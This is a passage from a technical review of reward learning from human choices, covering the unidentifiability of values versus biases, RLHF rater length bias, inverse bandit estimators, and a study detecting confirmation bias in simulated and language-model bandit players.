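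The result about reversed signs is more secure because it does not depend on the conjecture. Even so, theories of "similar complexity" can differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair starts out about a thousand times less likely than the true pair. Those odds could reasonably satisfy a defender of Occam's razor, but they depend on the language used to describe the theories. A different language could assign the ten extra bits to the true pair instead, and because observation would never correct this, choosing the language amounts to assuming the answer.

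Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because physics also has rival theories that fit all possible data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore this theory because it makes the same predictions, which are mostly what they need. An AI system that maximises someone's reward must also separate the person's preferences, which it acts on, from their biases, which it tries to overcome. A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. The system might conclude that this person would rather not need coffee, and help them cut down. Similar reasoning could lead it to conclude that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Both conclusions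 can fit everything people currently do.

Some readers have doubted that the framework describes anything real. One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asked what the values of a retractable pen are, given that pressing a button changes what it does. Another suggested that a reward function is real only when an agent predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the highest-scoring one, as a chess program does. Armstrong replied to the chess examples by imagining a program that is reluctant to lose its bishops. Keeping them might be part of its goal, or its goal might be to win and its value for bishops might be badly programmed. The scores inside the program would be the same either way, so even when an agent explicitly maximises a number, we can't tell from the number whether it is the agent's goal or a faulty estimate of that goal.

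### Assumptions about what counts as error

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that reward learning needs normative assumptions, meaning premises about which rewards are likely and which behaviour counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these premises. Yet people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share some normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

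Ordinary RLHF already includes such an assumption. Anyone who uses the Bradley–Terry model with a positive β assumes that raters try to pick the better answer and that every consistent influence on their choices is part of what they want. The first assumption is hard to dispute, and it rules out the perverse rater. The second also rules out the biased rater, which is how a length bias ends up in the reward. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values in this way and then optimise for them.

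A developer could instead assume that length has no value in itself. The fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.5, and comparisons between answers with the same content show that length contributes 1. Subtracting 1 from B puts A ahead by 0.5, which is correct in this example. But the rater would make the same choices if the extra detail were worth 0.6 to them and only the remaining 0.4 were bias. B's true reward would then be 1.1, which is 0.1 higher than A's, and subtracting 1 would wrongly put A ahead.

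This difficulty arises in practice with answer length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for longer answers among the common errors in preference data, but also notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Methods that correct choices automatically have to decide which choices to treat as biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) acknowledges a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide what is true despite explicit human feedback. Formal guarantees also depend on premises. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that existing methods for uncovering hidden causes in data need further assumptions to make those causes identifiable.

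Asking raters about their choices does not settle whether those choices reflect a preference or a bias. A rater might say afterwards, "I picked the long one because it looked thorough, but the short one was better." This statement is itself behaviour, so an observer who already knows everything the rater would do learns nothing new from it. A rater who values length but is embarrassed about it might say the same thing. Trusting people's considered statements over their quick choices is probably sensible in most cases, but it is a normative assumption, and a fallible one, because such statements depend heavily on the wording and order of questions.

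Looking inside the decision process could help more. An appendix to the preprint describes Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Both explanations predict the same call, but an observer who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when that estimate is high or low. The observer would still need to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents Alice's chance of winning. This is much harder to establish for a human brain, which has no labelled variables.

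Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from behaviour by assuming it is fairly close to rational. This assumption is weaker than the Bradley–Terry model, but it is still normative.

### What remains ambiguous when the choice model is known

A milder ambiguity remains even when the bias is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions still fit the data, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how people turn rewards into choices, including β.

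Their setting is a task with many steps, such as a robot crossing a room. Each step earns a reward, and the value of a whole sequence is the sum of its rewards, with each later step multiplied by a further factor of γ, a discount slightly below 1. Raters compare two sequences according to the Bradley–Terry model. If they compare sequences of every length and starting point, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete sequences from the task's usual starting points, the learner can no longer tell exactly when the reward arrives. Any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state, gives another reward function that fits equally well:

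new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In a two-step task with discount factor γ = 0.9, where the first step earns 0 and the second earns 10, the total value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the potential Φ is 5 for the middle state and 0 for the start and the end, the first step earns 4.5 and the second earns 5, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. This change, called potential shaping, moves reward between steps without altering how the sequences compare. When raters judge whole replies to a single prompt, potential shaping only adds the same constant to every reply's reward.

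Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. A learned reward is good enough for training if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy.

| What the choices leave open | When it is harmless to the final policy |
|---|---|
| A constant added to every reply to a prompt | Always |
| When reward arrives, up to potential shaping | Always, for an optimal policy |
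| The overall scale of the rewards, if β is unknown | For an optimal policy; otherwise developers must adjust the drift penalty |
| The reward of steps that never occur in training | If they never occur in use either |
| The size of the gaps, if raters never make errors | If actions have certain outcomes |
| Whether an influence on choices is a preference or a bias | Only if both explanations favour the same policy |

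The size of the gaps between the outcomes' values matters when outcomes are uncertain, because the policy has to weigh risks. Suppose a robot can take a safe route or a risky one that has an equal chance of leading to the best or the worst outcome. If the worst, safe and best outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, the risky route is better, with an average of 5. If they are worth 0, 9 and 10, the safe route is better. A rater who never makes mistakes would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases. A Bradley–Terry rater's errors would distinguish the two cases, but Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not.

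A change of environment can also turn a harmless ambiguity into a harmful one. If the new environment contains situations that were unreachable in the old one, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises. Learning from demonstrations is riskier still. If an action leads half the time to a state worth 2 and half the time to a state worth 0, a person's decision to take it depends only on the average, so a reward function with the two values swapped fits just as well. If the action always leads to the first state in the new environment, one function values it at 2 and the other at 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be essentially arbitrary wherever actions have different consequences from before.

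All of these results assume that the learner's model of how people choose is correct, and the paper leaves incorrect models to future work. In the length example, a learner that accounts for the 1 the rater adds to long answers will recover A's lead of 0.5, while one that assumes the plain Bradley–Terry model will put B ahead.

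## Recovering rewards by watching someone learn a bandit

The results so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. People who are still finding out what they like choose differently as they learn, and an observer can use those changes as extra evidence about their rewards. Researchers have mostly studied this with multi-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns about their average rewards only by trying them. The inverse bandit problem is to estimate those averages from the player's choices alone.

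### How raters differ from bandit players

In RLHF for language models, the prompt corresponds to a context, the situation in which a player chooses. Each possible response is an arm, and a comparison is a choice between two arms. The true reward of a response corresponds to an arm's average payoff. The developer sees the choices but not the rewards.

| | Bandit player | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The same arms every round | Usually two responses to a new prompt |
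| Evidence before choosing | Payoffs from earlier tries | The text of both responses |
| Feedback after choosing | The payoff of the chosen arm | Usually none |
| Who decides what gets tried | The player | The developer |

The lack of feedback matters most for bias. Someone who keeps going back to a bad restaurant will probably notice that the food is bad, but a rater who prefers a wrong explanation of why the sky is blue usually never finds out that it is wrong. We therefore have little reason to expect their thousandth judgement to be better than their first.

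The developer has an advantage over someone watching a bandit player, because the developer chooses the questions. Once the player has found the best arm, they stop trying the others, and the observer learns nothing more about those arms. A developer can ask for a comparison of any two responses, including two bad ones.

In the simplest bandits, the arms also share no features, so trying one reveals nothing about the others, whereas responses have features in common, such as length and tone.

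### Why exploration reveals the gaps

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed analysis of the problem, in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. They consider a single player whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and define an arm's gap as the best arm's average payoff minus its own. The observer knows the highest average payoff, which fixes the zero point of the scale, but not which arm has it.

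Suppose a red arm gives an average reward of 0.7 and a blue arm gives 0.5. A player who already knows this pulls red every time, and would do the same if blue's average were 0.69 or 0. An observer can tell from the player's choices that blue is no better than red, but not how much worse it is.

A player who starts out ignorant has to try both arms, and the number of times they try blue depends on the gap. A gap of 0.5 becomes obvious within about a hundred tries, while a gap of 0.05 can take thousands. We can therefore learn something about how bad blue is from when the player gives up on it.

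One standard strategy, the upper-confidence-bound rule, makes this precise. The player adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus for an arm that the player has tried n times in a game of T rounds is

bonus = √(2 · ln(T) / n)

The learner keeps returning to the blue arm until its bonus shrinks to about the size of the gap, which happens after about 2 ln(T)/gap² tries. An observer who counts n tries can therefore estimate the gap as √(2 ln(T)/n). With 10,000 rounds, ln(T) is 9.21, so 461 tries of the blue arm imply a gap of √(18.42/461), or about 0.2.

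This estimate is rough because it ignores the small bonus on the red arm. It also depends on the player's rule for choosing arms. Guo and colleagues describe a player who picks arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the arm with the best average. In a two-armed game of 10,000 rounds, this player would pick randomly for about 464 rounds and try blue about 232 times, regardless of blue's rewards. The formula would return a gap of 0.28 whether the true gap was 0.2 or 0.8. This player does reasonably well on every bandit, but an observer can learn only which arm had the better average from its choices.

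### Two estimators that use the player's rule

Guo and colleagues therefore build a separate estimator for each kind of player. For the upper-confidence-bound player, they look for the last time the player pulls blue before going back to red. The player is switching preference at that point, so the two totals must be nearly equal, and the gap must be close to the difference between the bonuses. If the player has tried blue 461 times and red 9,500 times by then, the bonuses are 0.20 and 0.04, and the estimated gap is 0.16 rather than 0.2.

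The other estimator is for a player who tries every remaining arm in turn and permanently drops one when its average falls below the leader's by twice the bonus. The gap between the two arms is about twice the bonus at the dropped arm's last try. If the player drops blue after 461 tries, the estimated gap is 0.40.

So the same 461 tries imply a gap of 0.16 for one player and 0.40 for the other. More data would not correct the error from using the wrong rule. The rough formula, applied to the eliminating player, returns 0.2 instead of 0.4 after 10,000 rounds and would still return about 0.2 after a million.

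How accurate can any estimator be? Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds even if the observer knows the player's rule. For a bandit with yes-or-no payoffs and averages between 0.25 and 0.75, they show that there is a second bandit such that every estimator has an expected error of at least

(1/16) · min(1, 1/√n)

on one of the two, where n is the number of times the player is expected to try the arm in the first bandit. The proof gives the observer more than the inverse problem allows, namely the payoffs themselves. Even then, n random payoffs determine an average only to within an error proportional to 1/√n. For 461 tries the bound is about 0.003, which is too small to be a practical worry, but its shape is informative. Halving it takes four times as many tries of an arm that the player would rather avoid.

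Both estimators achieve the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The observer therefore loses little by seeing only the choices, if they know the rule that produced them.

Better players, who have less total regret, are therefore harder to learn from. With two arms, the estimation error is proportional to √(gap/regret), so cutting regret to a quarter doubles the error.

If the observer knows the form of the bonus but not its overall size, the estimated gaps are all wrong by the same factor. The observer can still tell when one arm's gap is twice another's. The unknown β in the Bradley–Terry model creates the same ambiguity of scale.

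### Tests on simulated players

In their main simulation, Guo and colleagues used two arms with average payoffs of 1 and 0.5, games of 500 to 5,000 rounds, and two versions of each player, one exploring more than the other. The reward estimates were more accurate for the version that explored more. When they plotted squared error against regret, the results for the two versions fell on nearly the same line. The squared error roughly halved whenever regret doubled, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the player tried them least.

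They also tested the upper-confidence-bound estimator on more realistic payoffs. In one test, the arms were ways of charging a battery and the payoff was the battery's expected lifetime, with lifetimes drawn from distributions fitted to laboratory measurements and physical simulations. The estimates for 20 charging methods improved as the record got longer. In another test, based on measurements of how fruit-fly genes affect the influenza virus, the error for one gene barely changed as the number of arms rose from 100 to 400.

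In all of these tests, the player was a program running a rule that the estimator assumed. This is realistic for engineers who search for a good charging method with a standard algorithm and log what they try, but much less so for people, who often choose partly at random. Guo and colleagues leave randomised players to future work.

### What an observer can learn without knowing the rule

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can learn about the rewards under weaker assumptions about the player. They consider two kinds of player, and their results extend to tasks with several states.

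The first is a no-regret player, whose average loss per round tends to zero. The second is a Boltzmann learner, who picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(β · estimated reward). This learner's estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough that the average error also tends to zero.

| What the observer wants | No-regret player | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| An arm close to the best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
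| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every arm | Impossible | Guaranteed |

An observer can easily find a good arm by watching a no-regret player and predicting that the best arm is the one the player pulled last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the player's regret.

The proof of the impossibility result uses a player who always pulls the first arm. This player has no regret if the first arm is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all the arms are worth the same. No method can be right in both cases, so in at least one of them the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But this player never explores, and would do badly if another arm were better. Guo's player, who explores at random and then commits to one arm, is a more convincing example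 because they have low regret on every bandit and still hide the gaps between the arms' values.

These impossibility results don't contradict Guo's estimators, which assume a known rule. They show that having low regret is not enough by itself.

For the Boltzmann learner, the observer can estimate the reward gap between two arms by counting how often the player pulls each one, taking the difference of the logarithms and dividing by β. The same calculation turns 73% of choices into a reward gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the true gap is 1 and β is 1, but the player chooses at random for the first 100 rounds before learning the true rewards. The calculation gives an expected gap of about 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000, because the early mistakes become a smaller share of the record.

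The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it is weak for any arm that the player rarely pulls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that Boltzmann choice is not a model of exploration. Their player keeps making mistakes at a steady rate even after learning every reward exactly, and those mistakes show the observer how good the other arms are.

Like the paper, the table lists finding a good arm under a Boltzmann learner as a conjecture, but a weaker guarantee already follows from the result about rewards. If the observer estimates every arm's reward to within 0.05, the arm it ranks first is at most 0.1 worse than the best. The conjectured limit on the error would not depend on how rarely the player pulls some arm.

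### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of mistake

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that tries to help the player. In each round the player asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the player sees the payoff. The robot sees only the requests. This setup is closer to RLHF in one respect, because the robot controls which arms get tried, much as a developer controls which responses raters compare.

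They compare robots that model the player's learning with robots that assume the player already knows the payoffs and sometimes errs at random. The second assumption is a bandit version of treating raters' errors as noise.

The first test measured inference alone. The score was the log of the probability density that the observer assigned to the true payoffs after watching five choices. An observer who ignored the choices would score zero. When the player usually pulled the arm with the best average so far, an observer with the correct model of the player scored 0.49, while one who assumed random errors scored −0.23, which is worse than ignoring the choices.

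In the main experiment, the robot helped for 50 rounds on bandits with four arms, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. The same player gained about 2.1 in total reward with a robot trained on the correct model, but lost about 4.0 with a robot that assumed random errors. Assuming the wrong learning rule also reduced the total reward in some cases. For example, this player lost about 2.2 with a robot trained to help someone who samples arms according to their chance of being best.

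Misreading a learner does so much harm because a learner's mistakes can reinforce themselves. Chan and colleagues prove this for a player who always asks for the arm with the best record and a robot that always pulls the arm the player has asked for most. If the better arm happens to give low rewards early on, the player stops asking for it. The robot takes the requests as evidence that the other arm is better, and with some probability the pair never returns to the better arm.

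A player's skill is also a poor guide to how much an observer can learn. A player who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" keeps the same arm after a payoff of 1 and switches after a payoff of 0. This is a bad long-run strategy because the player keeps abandoning the best arm, but it reveals every payoff to the observer. If the player stays after 60 of 100 pulls of an arm, the arm paid out 60 times. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot helping this player can do as well as the best possible player who sees the payoffs directly. In their experiment, the pair had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best player without help.

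Across 12 combinations of player and robot, regret was lower when the player's first five choices carried more information about which arm was best (correlation −0.82). Players who chose less randomly tended to be easier to help. The Boltzmann learner's randomness is useful, but only because its chance of a mistake depends on the size of the gap between the arms' payoffs. If a player instead picks a random arm 10% of the time, whatever the payoffs, those random choices reveal nothing about the gaps.

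All of these players were also programs. Chan and colleagues list the lack of realistic human strategies as a main limitation of their work, and their results with wrong models of the player show how much this could matter.

### Many players with similar tastes

Another version of the inverse bandit problem replaces the single learner with many players who have already finished learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each player always pulls their own favourite arm. Nobody explores, so evidence about the other arms has to come from disagreement between players.

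Each arm has features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The group has a set of true weights, and each player's weights are the true ones plus independent random errors. The task is to use the share of players who favour each arm to find the arm that is best according to the true weights.

The most popular arm need not be the best. Suppose three restaurants have the following scores for food and service, and the true weight on each feature is 1.

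| Restaurant | Food | Service | True reward | Share of players who favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Good food | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Good service | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |

The shares are calculated assuming that the errors in each player's weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Players who care somewhat more about food than service prefer the second restaurant, and those who care somewhat more about service prefer the third. Only players who weigh food and service about equally choose the balanced restaurant, although it is the best for the group.

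Random variation in what people value can produce a systematic bias in what they choose. The errors in the weights favour neither feature and would average out over many players, but the errors in the choices consistently count against the balanced restaurant.

Noothigattu and colleagues recover the best arm by searching for weights that would produce the observed shares. They tested the method on this family of examples with 500 simulated players, varying the best arm's lead over the others. For a range of leads, the best arm was the least popular, so picking the most popular arm failed, but the method recovered the best arm in essentially every run. Its accuracy fell when the best arm was hardly better than the others or when the players' weights varied enormously.

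The method requires knowledge of the arms' features and the distribution of the errors. If all the players gave too much weight to food, the method would include that excess in its estimate of the true weights. Even when the errors average out and the observer knows their distribution, the best arm is not always identifiable. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case with four features in which two different sets of true weights each lead exactly a third of the players to every arm, although the best arm differs. Observing more players would not help distinguish the two sets. Given the share of players who choose each arm, their method can at least check whether a different arm could also be the best.

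### Players who choose in changing contexts

Prompts differ from one another, so a bandit with changing contexts matches RLHF better than one with fixed arms. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applies the idea to liver transplants. For each available organ, the arms are the patients on the waiting list, and the context describes how each patient matches the organ on eight features, such as age and blood type. The observer sees the contexts and the doctors' choices but not how the doctors judged the results. As with a reward model, what the observer learns about a feature in one case carries over to the next. *IBCB* (2024) extends this approach to decision-makers who update their strategy in batches.

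Hüyük and colleagues propose two methods. The first assumes that the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as results come in, and estimates both the true weights on the features and the doctors' beliefs at each date. The second assumes only that beliefs change smoothly, so it suits people who get worse as well as better. One of the paper's simulated decision-makers learns the true weights and then partly forgets them.

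The second method produces a history of what the doctors appeared to value, but because it makes a weaker assumption, it can't identify the date when those apparent values were closest to the truth. Some of the methods the paper uses for comparison resolve this by adding an assumption, such as that later choices are better than earlier ones.

### The assumption that errors fade

Most of this work relies on the player's errors fading with experience. Guo's players base their choices on average payoffs, which approach the true values as they try an arm more often. Chan's robot can reliably find the best arm if the player most often asks for the arm with the highest average so far. Both of Abdel Sadek's players improve by definition. Noothigattu's players don't learn, but their errors cancel out across the group.

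A bias that never fades breaks this assumption. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) considers players who avoid variable payoffs, and gives the robot direct information about how variable each arm is.

Suppose red pays 0.6 on average and blue pays 0.4, but the player always experiences blue's payoffs as 0.1 higher than they are. An upper-confidence-bound player with this bias still settles on red, so their average loss per round tends to zero and they count as a no-regret player. But they keep trying blue as often as if the gap were 0.1, so Guo's estimator will correctly identify red as the better arm but converge on a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

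If the bias is 0.3, the player settles on blue, and the estimate will be that blue is better by 0.1. This player loses 0.2 per round indefinitely, which violates the no-regret assumption. An observer who never sees the payoffs cannot check that assumption, because a player for whom blue really is better by 0.1 would make the same choices.

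## A bandit player with confirmation bias

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues study players whose bias may never fade. They ask when an observer who sees only the choices can distinguish a biased player from an unbiased one, and what else the observer can try if watching is not enough.

### Thompson sampling

The players choose by Thompson sampling, a strategy from 1933. Each pull of an arm ends in success (a payoff of 1) or failure (0). A player's belief about an arm's success rate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts, a and b. The counts start at values that represent the player's initial opinion of the arm, and the player adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure. The player expects a success rate of a/(a + b), and the curve narrows as the counts grow. In each round, the player draws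 a random number from each arm's curve and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the example of a player who has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of one arm, 400 in 1,000 tries of another, and 2 in 5 tries of a third. A player using Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. This player will pull the first arm 82% of the time and the barely tested third arm 18% of the time, and will practically never return to the second. Uncertain arms get another chance because their draws sometimes come out high. Someone who always pulls the arm with the best record can get stuck on a bad arm after a couple of lucky payoffs. If a player using Thompson sampling also gets stuck, we should suspect that they misperceive payoffs.

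### Misreading payoffs

Biechy and colleagues assume that bias affects only what the player sees, and that the player reasons correctly about what they think they saw. They define two kinds of bias.

A player with a fixed misperception sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever they already believe about the arm. An unbiased player has u = 1 and v = 0.

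A player with confirmation bias discounts bad news about an arm they favour. They recognise every success, but the more they expect from an arm, the more often they count its failures as successes. If m is the success rate they expect, their chance of recognising a failure is at most

C · (1 − m)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a player who expects an arm to succeed half the time recognises a quarter of its failures. A player who expects 90% recognises one in a hundred. A further parameter, γ, sets a minimum level of bias, so that the player misreads at least a share γ · m of failures even when C is large.

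### Why choices cannot reveal a fixed misperception

Suppose a player with a fixed misperception pulls an arm whose true success rate is μ. They see a success either because the arm succeeded and they perceived it correctly, which has probability uμ, or because it failed and they misread it, which has probability v(1 − μ). The success rate they experience is therefore

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Now take an unbiased player with the same initial beliefs in a different bandit, where every arm's true success rate is ν. Both players have the same probability of pulling each arm in the first round, and the same probability of recording a success whichever arm they pull. If they have recorded the same history up to some round, they have the same beliefs, so their next choice and recorded outcome also have the same probabilities. By induction, every possible history has the same probability for both players,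 however long the game. The observer sees only the choices, so every sequence the observer could see also has the same probability for both players.

The two players are observationally equivalent, so any method of guessing from their choices will label both as biased equally often. A method that correctly identifies 70% of biased players will also mislabel 70% of unbiased ones. The proof works for any rule that uses only the recorded history, not just Thompson sampling.

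Biechy and colleagues checked the result by simulating 10,000 players of each kind and training standard classifiers to tell them apart. Accuracy was 0.500 ± 0.003 for games of 25 to 800 rounds. This mostly confirms that the code matches the theorem, since any other accuracy would have pointed to a mistake. An observer who also saw the payoffs could soon tell the two players apart. A developer who knows the right answers to some of the prompts has a similar advantage.

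### An undetectable bias can be harmless

Suppose four arms have true success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the rates that two players with opposite misperceptions would experience.

| Arm | True rate | u = 0.9, v = 0.2 | u = 0.2, v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, the arms keep their order and the player still ends up on arm 2. Every gap shrinks to u − v = 0.7 times its true size, so the player needs about twice as many tries to learn that arm 3 is worse than arm 2, but their loss per round still tends to zero. An observer who assumes the player is unbiased will identify the best arm and get the relative sizes of the gaps right. Only the overall scale will be wrong, as it is when β is unknown. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences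 in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) similarly finds that, with comparison feedback, a bias that narrows the gap between the best and second-best options increases the amount of data needed to find the best one.

Swapping u and v reverses the order. The player settles on arm 4, the worst of the four, and loses 0.5 per round indefinitely. An observer who assumes the choices reflect the player's true preferences will rank the arms in reverse.

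Neither bias can be detected from choices. In further tests with 500 rounds, the classifiers again did no better than chance, both for a very mild misperception (u = 0.95, v = 0.05) and for one that reversed the order (u = 0.3, v = 0.8). A developer who fails to detect a bias therefore cannot infer whether it does harm, which depends on whether the best arm still looks best.

A player who misreads most successes and most failures is unusual, but overrating a single arm can also do lasting harm, as it did for the earlier player who settled on blue. The equivalence proof covers this case too, because it holds even if each arm has its own u and v. A player who overrates one arm is closer to a rater who overrates only long answers.

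### How confirmation bias traps a player

Biechy and colleagues prove that a player with confirmation bias has a positive probability of pulling an inferior arm in every round without ever recognising a failure. The player's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas an unbiased player's grows only logarithmically.

The player can get trapped because each apparent success raises their expectations, which makes the next failure harder to recognise. After n apparent successes in a row, the chance of recognising a failure shrinks roughly as 1/n^p. Because p is greater than 1, the sum of these chances over infinitely many rounds is finite, so there is some chance that the player never recognises a failure.

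To stay stuck on one arm, the player must also never switch to another. The chance that another arm's draw comes out highest shrinks as 1/n^b, where b is the smallest failure count in the player's beliefs about the other arms, so the theorem requires b to be greater than 1. A player with a completely open mind about an untried arm has b = 1 for it and will eventually try it. But a single recognised failure raises that count to 2, so the player can still get stuck later.

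Biechy and colleagues simulated the trap on the four arms in the table. Players initially expected arm 1 to succeed two thirds of the time, though its true rate was one half, and expected each of the other arms to succeed a quarter of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased players had lost 17 times as much as unbiased players with the same initial beliefs. About 46% of the biased players were stuck on arm 1, and others had settled on different inferior arms. The ratio would be higher in a longer game, because biased players kept losing about 0.3 per round while the unbiased players' loss per round fell towards zero.

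The simulation used a very strong bias, with C = 1 and p = 2. On their first pull of arm 1, these players would recognise a failure only 11% of the time, and after seven apparent successes only 1% of the time. They misread 44% of failures even on arms they expected to be bad. Because the bias was so strong and the players' initial beliefs favoured a mediocre arm, the factor of 17 illustrates how much harm the mechanism can do and should not be read as an estimate of what people lose.

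Evidence that people learn with confirmation bias is mixed. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had 20 people play a two-armed bandit that showed the payoffs of both arms after every choice. Participants learned more from outcomes that supported their choice, such as a failure of the arm they had rejected, than from outcomes that counted against it. But Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, showed that a habit of repeating earlier choices can produce the same pattern. In their own data, from 143 people in each version of the task, the apparent bias disappeared once the model allowed for habit. It remained in one of two older datasets they reanalysed. An observer who sees only the choices, and not the payoffs as these researchers did,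 has even less chance of distinguishing bias from habit.

Milder forms of the bias can even help. In simulations from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, players who learned more from successes than from failures chose the better arm more often. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* also cites a decade of research suggesting that confirmation bias can benefit individuals. Biechy's players make a permanent mistake because they eventually stop noticing failures, whereas players with a milder bias still learn from failures, only more slowly.

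### Forcing failures to expose the bias

An observer can exploit a weakness in confirmation bias by making an arm fail repeatedly. An unbiased player will give up on the arm, while a player with confirmation bias may count the failures as successes and become even more confident in it.

In the main test, the player initially expects a success rate of 83% from one arm and less than 40% from two others. The observer forces them to pull the favoured arm and makes it fail every time. After 16 failures, an unbiased player expects a success rate of 23% from that arm and will probably switch. A biased player who has misread all 16 expects a success rate of 95%. The observer then lets the player choose freely, and concludes that they are biased if they pick the same arm again. After 16 failures, this guess is right about 95% of the time.

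A gentler protocol lets the player choose freely in every round and makes the arm fail only when they choose it. It takes 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but an unbiased player experiences only 9.6 failures on average because they soon stop choosing the arm. The theorem guarantees separation within 260 rounds of forced failures, so its bound is very loose here.

The test is easy partly because the bias is again extreme. With C = 0.01 and p = 2, the biased player has less than a 0.2% chance of ever recognising any of the failures. The guarantee does not cover a player with the same initial beliefs and C = 1, the value in the regret simulation, but the method still works in practice for somewhat weaker biases. At C = 3, separation took 18 forced failures, or 34 rounds of the gentler protocol. At C = 4, it took about 24 forced failures, but the gentler protocol did not reach the target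 within 600 rounds.

Each theorem covers only one of the two biases, and two questions remain open.

| Question | Fixed misperception | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Can choices alone reveal the bias? | No | Open |
| Can forced failures reveal it? | Not if v = 0; open if v > 0 | Yes, if the player is already confident enough |

When v = 0, the player always recognises failures, just as an unbiased player does, so forcing failures does not reveal the bias. When v = 0.2, the player would mistake about three of 16 forced failures for successes, while an unbiased player would mistake none. This difference should eventually affect the player's choices, but Biechy and colleagues do not work out which interventions would identify the bias, or how quickly.

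Detecting a bias is also not enough to recover the reward. An observer who knew that u = 0.9 and v = 0.2 could convert an experienced rate of 0.76 back into the true 0.8 by subtracting v and dividing by u − v. However, the test does not estimate u and v, and it was not designed for fixed misperceptions. Confirmation bias is even harder to correct for. Once trapped, the player pulls the same arm whether it succeeds 50% of the time or 10%, so an observer can learn almost nothing about the arm's success rate from the player's later choices.

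### Tests on a language model

All the players in these simulations were programs, and the study had no human participants. An appendix adds tests with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as observer and player.

The model, acting as an observer, scored between 0.488 and 0.507 when it had only the choices of players with and without a fixed misperception, which is no better than chance. When it also had a record of the forced failures and had to identify confirmation bias, its accuracy reached 0.68, or 0.55 with the gentler protocol. Its confidence scores were much more informative than its verdicts, and at best it gave a random biased player a higher score than a random unbiased player 92% of the time. The model could evidently rank the players, but it used the wrong cutoff for calling a player biased.

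To test for confirmation bias in the model itself, the researchers gave it either an arm's track record or a stated success rate, then showed it an outcome and asked it to report what happened. It always reported successes correctly. When given a track record, it misreported failures as successes more often as its expected success rate rose, peaking at 35% when the expected rate was 83%.

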